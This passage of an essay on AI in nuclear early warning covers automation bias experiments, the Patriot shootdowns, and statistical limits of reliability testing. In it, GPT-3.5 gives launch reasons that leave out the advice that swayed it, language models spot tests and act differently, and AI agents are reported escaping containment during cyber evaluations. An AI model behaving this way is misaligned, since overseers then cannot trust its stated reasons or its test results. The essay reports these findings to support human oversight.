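Deciding whether to launch is part of the fourth task, but the AI also changed how people did the third. People who had a reliable AI raised their estimates of the chance of attack, even though the indicators did little to justify this. People who had seen the AI fail gave about the same estimates as people without one. People tended to launch once their estimate passed about 61 per cent, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67 per cent would probably have launched.

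Deferring to the AI was a mistake here, but an understandable one. The AI used the same 25 indicators as the participants, so its assessment added no new evidence. But participants had only about four seconds for each indicator, and after four good assessments, the AI might well have detected something they had missed. Petrov's position was more like that of the people who had seen the AI fail, because he knew that his system was new and had flaws.

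Tao also gave the test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each model ten times under each of the three conditions. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from an AI that had been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 said the indicators looked dangerous and did not cite the AI's advice, even though it had never launched on the same indicators without advice. An officer who asked such a model why it expected an attack could therefore get a misleading answer. Both models are now several generations old, and ten runs per condition is very few.

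The human results have limits too. About 68 per cent of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and answering a survey is very different from working in a warning centre. The main result depends on a single crisis. No group received the same bad advice from a person, so we can't tell whether participants deferred to the adviser because it was a machine or just because it had been right before. Tao acknowledges all this and thinks the effect could be smaller or larger in reality. Officers might be more careful when lives are at stake, but they would also be under more stress and might have trusted their system for years rather than for four practice rounds.

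### Advice from people and from AI

A much larger experiment did compare AI and human advisers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly chose whether its advice was right.

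People changed their answer in 23 per cent of these cases. They did so most often for the human analyst when the adviser was extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. So people don't always prefer a machine's advice, and some participants in the Petrov experiment might have followed a trusted human analyst just as readily.

The study's best-known finding is that reliance varied with people's background in AI, which combined their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI are overconfident and trust it too much, while those who know more are also aware of its limits.

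That explanation may be right, but the curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Changing an answer is only automation bias if the advice didn't justify the change. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone that bad at a task has good reason to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested, though a warning officer with years of training would have less reason to.

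Kahn and colleagues later ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the original sample who had been to university. This time they analysed right and wrong advice separately. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, skill in the practice rounds and views of AI. Background in AI made no clear difference to these errors, which casts some doubt on the earlier curve. However, the researchers tested only for a straight-line effect, so they would probably have missed a rise followed by a fall.

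West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may have helped. They can't prove it, because the academy also selects its students and the cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-judged trust. But those advisers were wrong as often as the others. The cadets couldn't have known that, but it shows why a label such as "extensively tested" needs to be true.

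The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials and concludes that people reject good advice much more often than they follow bad advice, but I would not rely on the 45 per cent figure.

 

About half of the advice was right, so 45 per cent of all trials would be roughly 90 per cent of those with right advice. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but its total of 1,592 civilian trials is close to the 1,560 expected from counting every easier round with AI advice. The 45 per cent therefore probably includes many people who had agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change.

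### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

At the start of the Iraq War in 2003, American crews operating Patriot, an air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, in separate incidents that killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe had both failed. The crews made the final decision on whether to fire, but they trusted the wrong signals from their radar.

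Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found automation bias throughout the Patriot force, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question". A human was in the loop both times, so the case is a reason not to rely on having one. The crews' error was the opposite of the one made on the Vincennes in 1988, where the crew misread largely correct data.

But automation bias in the individual operator may be only part of the explanation. Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice in the force favoured the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues point out that if the rules tell operators to trust a machine more than it deserves, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote them. An operator who follows such rules is obeying them, and training him to be more sceptical won't help much if he isn't allowed to act on his doubts.

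The same question comes up with Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected Hamas members. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for it, although up to 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders set a low threshold, which is a different problem from operators failing to notice errors.

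Two Patriot shootdowns show that deferring to the system's classification can kill people even when a trained crew has the authority to refuse. They can't show how often crews deferred to a wrong classification, or how often they were right to trust the system.

### Beliefs formed before the alarm

In all these cases, a person receives a machine's answer and then accepts or rejects it. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, is more worried about what happens earlier. In a September speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the most serious risks may come from AI speeding up decisions, acting on people's behalf and shaping "what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. He includes AI in conventional command and intelligence systems, which supply much of what a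 commander knows but which nuclear safeguards may not cover.

By Bayes' rule, the same alarm in the earlier example meant a 0.27 per cent chance of attack on an ordinary day and a 50 per cent chance on a day of crisis. Suppose that for a week AI-written summaries have described routine troop movements as preparations for war, so the officer mistakes an ordinary day for a crisis. The officer could then examine the alarm carefully, defer to nobody and still be badly wrong, because he or she started from the wrong base rate. Nobody would notice the automation bias, since the officer would seem to be using independent judgement.

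The closest real example is the false intelligence report that nearly caused a clash between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. Keating, citing CNN, writes that American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air. According to the Toyo Keizai article *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, the language model had apparently combined secret signals intelligence with material from the internet. People made every decision in this case, but they relied on a false report.

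Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, tells Keating that poor analysts have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their existing blind spots.

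Shanahan's argument is plausible but hard to test. An experimenter can count how often people accept a false alarm. Measuring how much months of AI summaries have changed a commander's view of an enemy is much harder, especially if nobody recorded that view beforehand.

### Checking against independent evidence

The best-supported remedy is to have people check the machine's assessment against evidence the machine hasn't processed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 also support independent checking.

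The Chinese ship may be another example. Toyo Keizai reports that officials looking for further corroboration discovered the mistake minutes before the operation was due to begin, but Keating says that CNN's report doesn't make clear how the error was discovered.

Leaving the raw data on the screen isn't enough. In Tao's experiment everyone could see all 25 indicators, and nearly a third of the people with a reliable AI still launched. They may not have had time to use the data. Messmer worries that operators of early-warning systems will have too little time or information to challenge a wrong answer. Software could give operators a list they can check in seconds, showing what each of the other sensors should report if the attack were real and whether it does.

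Like a second sensor, the check is of little use if it shares the machine's faults. A second AI that saw the first one's answer would probably repeat its mistakes, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deferred to AI advice at least as readily as people did. Tao therefore recommends running several systems in parallel, trained on different data and kept from exchanging results.

### Delaying the machine's answer

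Another proposal is to hide the machine's assessment until the officer has recorded their own, so that the officer has to look at the evidence and can't simply agree.

In both aircraft experiments, participants always gave an answer before they saw any advice. Many still switched to a wrong answer, so delaying the advice doesn't eliminate automation bias. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the delay reduced the bias. Comparing them with the Petrov experiment, where people saw the indicators and the AI's assessment together, would be misleading because the tasks were so different.

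Delaying the software's assessment would be difficult in a warning centre, because if a siren sounds only when the software suspects an attack, the siren reveals that assessment. Officers would have to assess ordinary launches in the same way as suspected attacks, without knowing which ones the software had classed as dangerous. That is feasible, since they see several launches on a normal shift, and it would produce a useful record of how often the officer and the software disagree and which of them is right. It would also take time, and people who have committed to an answer may be slow to give it up when the machine is right.

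### Training with deliberate errors

The Petrov experiment offers direct evidence for a cheap training measure, which is to let people see the machine fail. People who saw one failure in four practice crises had a launch rate of 9.1 per cent, almost the same as people with no AI.

It doesn't show that the training improved anyone's judgement, though. The fifth crisis contained only a wrong warning, so a person who had decided to ignore the AI would have done as well as one who had learned to spot its mistakes. The failure may have made people less willing to accept any warning without making them better at telling correct warnings from wrong ones. To find out, researchers would have to include correct warnings as well and count how many people rejected. There is some reason to worry that people would reject too many, because Horowitz and colleagues cite research showing that people lose confidence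 in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make a mistake.

The effect might also wear off. Participants received the bad advice minutes after the failure, whereas an officer might see a machine fail in a spring exercise and then watch it work perfectly until winter. Patriot operators now train on situations like those of 2003, according to Horowitz and colleagues, but we can't tell from that whether the training works. Exercises should also include attacks that the machine fails to report. Otherwise officers will learn to doubt its alarms but will still trust it when it reports nothing.

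Training individuals has limited effect if their organisation punishes doubt. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) recommends copying organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. These organisations study near misses, look harder for problems after a long period without failures, and let anyone raise an alarm and stop work. The US Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes disaster.

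These ideas are sensible, but if nuclear warning officers halt an assessment while missiles may be on their way, the effect for the next few minutes is the same as judging that there is no attack. Dietterich also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it can't handle its false alarms, and gives the example of a police officer whose body camera wrongly identifies someone during an armed confrontation. A warning crew may have time to check the machine's report when a missile is 25 minutes away, but probably not when it is eight.

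## How much testing can prove before the system is needed

Tests can put an upper limit on how often an officer or a program gets a warning wrong, and the limit falls as the number of test cases grows. But it applies only to cases like those in the test. Testers can use plenty of real harmless events to measure false alarms, but they have to invent every large nuclear attack they use to measure misses. An officer or a program could therefore pass every test and still miss a real attack.

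### The rule of three

Suppose a judge gets n independent cases right in a row. If p is the true chance of an error in each case, the chance of such a faultless run is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely the run. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

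p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians use the rule of three: if a judge makes no errors in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an error. If the judge makes one error, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the test needs about 47,000 trials.

The result is a 95 per cent upper limit, which means that a judge with a higher error rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a faultless run. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the judge's error rate is within the limit, because that chance also depends on what was known before the test.

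False alarms and misses need separate limits. The table applies the rule to the American record and to an imagined program.

| Record | Cases without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible threats that American officers dismissed, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2% |
| Threat assessment conferences in the same period | 4 | 53% |
| Imagined program that replays every day of satellite data since 1970 | About 20,500 | 1 day in 6,800 |
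| Large nuclear attacks, judged by anyone | 0 | 100% |

The second row uses the exact formula because 3 ÷ n is inaccurate for so few cases. The record in the last row is compatible with any miss rate.

Even the imagined program would set only a weak limit on the false alarm rate. At the illustrative base rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a single alarm would mean an attack was at least as likely as not only if false alarms occurred on no more than about one day in 365,000. Showing that would take about 1.1 million days, or 3,000 years, without a false alarm.

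The trials must also be independent. Running a language model 100 times on each of 300 scenarios produces 30,000 answers, but a model that gets a scenario wrong may do so all 100 times. The test is therefore closer to 300 trials as evidence about new scenarios, which gives a limit of 1 per cent. The nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from only 151 scenarios.

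### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that testing cannot show that software is reliable enough for aircraft controls. Its example is a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one.

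Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough. The two NASA researchers used failure data from six programs to project how each would improve if programmers kept finding and fixing bugs. Finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because each remaining bug shows up more rarely than the one before.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the answer that most of them give. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are unrelated, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But the failures may well be related. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

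A test of realistic length may not reveal this. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, although they would be over 300 times as common as if the versions failed independently. In the earlier example, a shared fault made a second alarm nearly worthless. The same problem would affect AI systems running in parallel. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

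Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly, unlike a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing cuts the expected time to the first failure from 1.1 million years to 16 days.

In 1979 and 1980, American officers considered a possible threat about twice a week. At that pace, a program that raised one false alarm in 1,000 years would be wrong in about 1 case in 100,000. Showing that a program is this reliable would take about 300,000 trials without an error. At one second per case, the program could finish them in three and a half days, but the testers would need 300,000 independent, realistic cases with known answers. Collecting that many real cases at twice a week would take about 3,000 years.

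### What prior evidence can add

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also concluded that testing alone cannot show very high reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

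Laplace's rule of succession shows how slowly a clean record builds confidence. If we start by treating every error rate as equally plausible and then see n trials without an error, the chance of n more is (n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1), which is just over a half when n is large. On that assumption, and counting each year as one trial, 20 years without an error gives only about an even chance of another 20.

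A Bayesian can reply that engineers seldom start from such ignorance. They may have proved mathematically that part of the program is correct, or they may know a similar program well. Suppose, with invented figures, that this evidence makes them 90 per cent sure that the program practically never errs, and leaves a 10 per cent chance that it errs in 1 case in 10,000. About 7,500 faultless trials, a quarter of the number the rule of three requires, would then lower that 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

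The tests do little to check a stronger claim. If the engineers' worry were an error rate of one in a million, the same 7,500 trials would lower the 10 per cent only to 9.9 per cent, and anyone who accepted the program would be relying almost entirely on the engineers' prior judgement. Strigini (2025), in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, recalls that Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion flights into a claimed fact. Strigini thinks engineers can sometimes prove a more modest claim, once a formal argument has shown what evidence is missing and they have found it.

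The design of the system can make such evidence easier to find, which is the idea behind *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*. A complex program produces the output, and a second program, simple enough that it might contain no faults, can block it. In missile warning, the second program could block any report of an attack that a different type of sensor did not support. Suppose the complex program raises a false alarm in 1 case in 10,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the simple program has a fault. The chance that the system issues a false alarm in any one case is then at most one in a million. Multiplying the two figures is reasonable because whether the simple program has a fault does not depend on which cases the complex program gets wrong.

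This is probably the most promising way to limit false alarms, but a faultless program only does what its specification requires, and the BMEWS specification did not account for the moon. Blocking alarms also makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed, because a real alarm has to pass both programs too.

### Importance sampling

Testers can learn more from fewer trials by using importance sampling, which means concentrating on situations where errors are likely and then adjusting the results for how common those situations are. Suppose one harmless event in 1,000 involves misleading sunlight, and a program raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of those events and in no others. Its overall false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who picks 1,000 harmless events at random has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms.

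If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 events sunlight cases, the program will raise about 50 false alarms. Sunlight is 500 times as common in this test as in reality, so each false alarm counts for only 1/500:

50 × (1 ÷ 500) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001

This is the true rate, 1 in 10,000. In practice the number of false alarms would vary, and the estimate would typically be off by about 14 per cent. Random testing would need about half a million events to be as accurate.

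The correction is right only if the tester knows how common awkward sunlight is. If it occurs in 1 event in 100, the true error rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate will also be too low if the tester overlooks another situation in which the program fails. If glints from a satellite make up 1 event in 10,000 and fool the program every time, the true error rate is double the estimate, but there is a 95 per cent chance that the 500 ordinary events in the test include no glint. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that importance sampling can badly underestimate a risk while the standard checks show nothing wrong.

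They instead calculate an upper limit on the error rate. They train a network to draw a boundary around the conditions that cause failures. They can guarantee that no failure lies outside it if making a condition more extreme never turns a failure back into a success. That assumption is plausible for a car with less and less room to brake, but it doesn't fit the 1983 false alarm, when sunlight fooled the Soviet satellite only because the angles happened to line up.

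### Searching for failures

Testers who don't know where a system's errors are can use a second program to look for them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied AI agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. In the median of five cases, the body fell over once in about 110,000 runs. By the rule of three, a tester using random starting positions would need more than 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall.

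The researchers trained a network to predict falls, using data from earlier versions of the agent that fell more often. They needed only about 33 runs to find a fall when they started from the positions the network rated most dangerous. They also used the network for importance sampling, which let them estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 runs instead of 510,000.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the final agent failing in similar ways to its predecessors. Developers of warning software could use an old version's mistakes to find mistakes in a new one, but they might miss a weakness that only the new version has. If they find no errors this way, they also still have no upper limit on the error rate, which a long run of random trials would give them.

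For misses, though, it may be better to search deliberately for attacks that a program fails to detect. The rule of three puts an upper limit on the average error rate over cases that arise by chance, but an enemy chooses how to attack. If a program misses 1 in 10,000 simulated attacks and the enemy can work out which one, the chance of a miss in a real war is close to 100 per cent.

### Failure types nobody has seen

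Testers would also like to know how likely a system is to fail in a way that nobody has imagined. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that estimates the chance of seeing a new type of failure from the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Many one-off failures suggest that more types are still to come. If 1,000 tests have produced eight types that appeared only once, the chance that the next test will show a new type is about 8 in 1,000.

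Developers often check their results as they go and stop when the figures look good, which makes ordinary confidence limits too optimistic. In November 2026, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, published a limit that stays valid however often developers check it. They imagine a gambler who bets that the chance of a new failure type is below some level u. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

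1 + λ × (u − z)

where z is 1 if the test shows a new failure type and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. As long as the chance of a new type is u or more, the bets do not favour the gambler, who then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. If the gambler does reach 20 dollars, the developers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the chance has fallen below u.

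With u at 10 per cent and the largest bet, each test that shows nothing new multiplies the money by 1.1. After 32 such tests in a row, close to the 30 that the rule of three requires, the gambler has more than 20 dollars. One new failure type cuts the money to a tenth, and the gambler needs about 24 more tests to recover. The full procedure averages over many bet sizes and starting times because new failures are common early in testing.

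The researchers tried it on records of AI agents that write software. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10 per cent. When an AI did some of the labelling, the number of sessions that needed a reliable label fell to 896, but the total rose to 8,943.

A limit of 10 per cent would be useless for nuclear warning. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take at least 30,000 tests, even if none of them showed anything new. The developers must also draw their test cases from the same mix of events as real use, or know exactly how the two mixes differ. They must also decide what counts as a new type. The procedure doesn't account for how much harm a failure would do, and the researchers note that no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected harm when an extremely rare event could do unlimited damage.

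### When test cases differ from real ones

All these methods depend on test cases that resemble real ones. Suppose 1 per cent of real events are of a kind missing from the test. After 30,000 trials without an error, the upper limit on the error rate for the other 99 per cent is 1 in 10,000, but the judge might get every event of the missing kind wrong. The overall limit is therefore about 1 per cent, a hundred times the figure from the rule of three, and another million such trials would hardly lower it.

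*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) treats a program's training data as part of the environment it was built for. A large nuclear attack would be outside that environment unless the simulated attacks in the data resembled it. Officers have never seen such an attack either. They may cope better with surprises than the program, but tests on familiar cases can't show whether they do.

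### Testing a program and testing a crew

Programs are much easier to test than people. Testers can run a program a million times, and the copy in each warning centre can be identical to the one they tested. A crew that took ten minutes over each case would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to get through 30,000 cases. By then it would have had far more practice than any ordinary crew, so its results wouldn't apply to other crews.

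Splitting the test cases among many crews creates a different problem, because crews are not identical. Suppose 100 crews each judge 300 cases without a mistake, making 30,000 trials in all. If 1 crew in 100 always got this kind of case wrong, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 tested was one of them. By the rule of three, up to 3 per cent of all crews could have this fault, however many cases each tested crew had judged correctly.

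A program doesn't have this problem, but its copies share every fault. When one officer misjudges an alarm, a colleague at another command post may get it right, whereas a second copy of the program will normally repeat the first one's mistake.

Updates also change the program that was tested. Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim needs test results for the exact configuration in use, and that any change to the model, its instructions or its tools means retesting whatever the change affects. Developers can easily rerun the old test, but if they fix each error it reveals, they gradually fit the program to that test. They then need new cases to support a new reliability claim, and if those cases are attacks, someone has to invent them. Officers also change through training, fatigue and new postings, but a whole staff rarely changes at once.

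### When the judge knows it is a test

Officers normally know when they are in a drill, and drills contain far more attacks than real life does. An officer who does well in drills might still miss a real attack after years of false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed far more targets when targets were rare.

Unannounced drills would be more realistic but much more dangerous, as the simulated attack on NORAD's screens in November 1979 showed. Advance notice kept a similar mistake in March 1980 harmless, but it also meant nobody had to decide whether an attack was real.

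Language models can also recognise tests, and they sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model makes mistakes in 0.1 per cent of the cases it takes for tests and 5 per cent of those it takes for real. If it recognises 90 per cent of the test cases, testers will measure an error rate of about 0.6 per cent. In real use, the rate would be 5 per cent if the model took every case for real. Running more trials would make the 0.6 per cent estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5 per cent.

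Developers can compare a model's answers when it mentions being tested with its answers when it doesn't. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In Tao's experiment, GPT-3.5's stated reasons for launching left out the advice that had probably changed its answer.

A model could also mistake a real attack for a test. Almost every nuclear attack on the United States described in its training text comes from an exercise, a novel or a film. The model therefore has good grounds to classify a report of 200 incoming missiles as a test, and that classification will be correct every time until a real attack occurs.

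Testers could get around this by letting the model judge live sensor data while hiding its answers from the officers on duty. This would give good evidence about how it handles harmless events, because the model could not tell the test from real work. It would give no evidence about missed attacks unless testers added simulated attacks to the model's copy of the data, which the model might recognise as simulated. Testers would also have to keep the model separate from the live warning system. Pan and colleagues mention cyber evaluations in which AI agents escaped their containment and affected real systems.

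### What fail-safe reviews could add

Some weaknesses are easier to find by inspecting a system than by testing it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed country to hold "fail-safe reviews" that take account of AI. These are regular, independent inspections of nuclear and related systems, meant to prevent the use of nuclear weapons by accident, through misjudgement or without authority. The group thinks AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that engineers can test a technology adequately.

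The proposal covers intelligence analysis and decision support as well as nuclear command. Reviewers could trace where AI-written summaries reach the officers who judge warnings, which testing the warning software alone would not reveal. They could also check whether two supposedly independent sensors share software, and whether the version in use is the one that passed the tests.

Past false alarms suggest that such inspections could be very useful. Before the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, a reviewer could have noticed, without simulating an attack, that NORAD tested software on its live computers and that its routine line check looked like an attack warning.

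A review doesn't produce an error rate, however, and in 1960 reviewers might have overlooked the moon as the designers did. A clean review is prior evidence, and its value depends on how good the reviewers are at finding faults. Governments could measure that by planting known faults in a copy of the system. If reviewers found eight of ten planted faults and 12 real ones, about three real faults would probably remain. That estimate assumes the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, which they may not be, because nobody can plant a fault they haven't thought of.

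## How to run a fair comparison

A well-designed test can show whether officers or a program judge a given set of warnings better, but it can't show how either would handle a real nuclear attack. The existing experiments weren't designed to make this comparison. Payne's games had no human players, and most of the people in Tao's Petrov experiment had no relevant expertise.

### People alone, a machine alone, and both together

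The test needs three arms. In the first, officers judge the cases alone. In the second, the program judges them alone. In the third, officers judge them with access to the program's assessment. Without the third arm, testers could not measure automation bias.

An officer can't judge the same case twice, because he or she will remember it. Testers can instead divide 60 cases and a group of officers into halves. One half of the officers judges cases 1 to 30 alone and 31 to 60 with the program, and the other half does the reverse. Together, the officers judge every case both ways, and neither method benefits from having the better officers.

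*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. It also proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That suits a study of general intelligence, but a missile-warning test needs trained warning officers. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, used 24 specialists and paid them to read about the field for four to 16 hours before they started. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human score. Using the best attempt would be too generous to people in a missile-warning test, because a government can't know in advance which officer will do best in a real alert. The average officer's score is a fairer standard, reported with the spread between officers.

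The human and the AI should get the same facts, each in a familiar form. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) warns that the way testers present a task can hide what a person or a machine is able to do. An officer used to a radar display may do badly with a table of numbers, and a language model may do badly with a picture of the display. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to publish any important differences between the human test and the AI test, along with the uncertainty in the human results.

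Judges must also be able to ask questions, as officers did when they checked other sensors in 1979 and 1980. Testers can prepare answers to likely questions, such as what the radar in Greenland shows, and release them after a realistic delay. Every judge should have the same deadline for a given case, perhaps eight minutes in some cases and 25 in others. A program may use that time to run the case repeatedly if it would do so in service.

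Each judge should give the probability that an attack is under way before giving a verdict of "attack" or "no attack". People who give the verdict first might choose a probability that justifies it. Testers should also tell every judge what share of the cases are attacks and how much worse a false alarm is than a miss. Otherwise an officer might assume that attacks are as rare as on an ordinary night, while the program's estimates are based on half the cases being attacks, and the scores would partly measure that difference.

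### Choosing the cases

Past alarms are the most realistic cases, but there are few of them. Baum and colleagues compiled a dataset of 60 incidents, but it also covers political crises, terrorist groups and accidents with bombs, so only some could become warning cases. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the easiest to reconstruct because declassified documents record the times and what staff at each command post saw.

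Real launches that turned out to be harmless are plentiful. Testers should draw them at random from the satellite record, since the launches people remember are unusually alarming. Testers have to simulate the attacks. These should include small attacks and attacks on the sensors themselves, and some should come from a team whose job is to deceive the judges.

Mixing these sources lets judges cheat as a classifier can in training, by telling real records from simulated ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem, in which a time traveller from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. Similarly, an officer who sees that a warning dates from 1987 can work out as easily as a language model that no attack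 followed. Testers should therefore remove the dates and blend real and simulated data so that they are hard to tell apart, as engineers can when they train a classifier.

A fair test needs both attacks and false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to always predict one. A test using only past nuclear alarms has the opposite fault, because it rewards a judge who always says "no attack".

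### Keeping famous incidents out of the test

A language model that has read about Petrov can dismiss his alarm without judging the evidence. Telling the model to forget what it has read doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about events that their training data probably covered, telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did better on these than on questions about events after their training. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap overall but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger gap than the others, although nearly all their written reasoning avoided later events. Testers therefore can't rule out memory by reading a model's explanation.

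Contamination may not explain all of that gap. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, note that a model legitimately has more information about the period just before its training ended, and that this information then goes out of date. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after the models' training ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a pattern auditors usually take as a sign of contamination.

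Zhang and Stadie also show that a faint memory of an incident can give a model most of the benefit of a full one. Suppose a model with no memory of a false alarm would put the chance of attack at 40 per cent, but a vague memory lowers its estimate to 20 per cent. Its squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is 75 per cent of the improvement it would get from remembering the outcome perfectly.

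Testers can disguise a case by changing names and dates. *SocietyBench* (2026) did this with five recent events, and restoring the real names and dates improved one measure of the models' judgement by only one point on average. This small improvement could mean that the models weren't relying on memory, or that they recognised the events despite the disguise.

Disguising a case can also remove evidence. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models predict cuts in companies' credit ratings from transcripts of calls with investors. Hiding names and figures made the predictions worse, even for calls held after the models' training, whose outcomes they could not have remembered. In a missile warning, the number of missiles and the position of the sun may be the most important facts. Testers should therefore replace such details with other realistic ones instead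 of deleting them, then check whether the right answer has changed. Jensen and colleagues' experts did something similar, rewriting situations from the historical literature until they no longer described a particular case.

To check whether a model has still memorised outcomes, testers can give it only an event's date and ask for the result. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, did this with figures for American economic growth. Models that could not have learned the answers in training still scored up to about 0.64 for the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5, because they had learned general patterns about dates and periods. Testers should therefore compare a suspect model's score with the score of a model that could not have learned the answers, rather than with chance.

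That is difficult for nuclear alarms. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents models trained only on text up to a fixed year, but the earliest cutoff is 1999, after all the famous alarms. A date alone also proves little, since "no attack" is the right answer for every date. A better check would be to describe the first minute of a disguised alarm and ask the model what caused it. A model that answers "sunlight on high clouds" before seeing any evidence for it has probably recognised Petrov's case.
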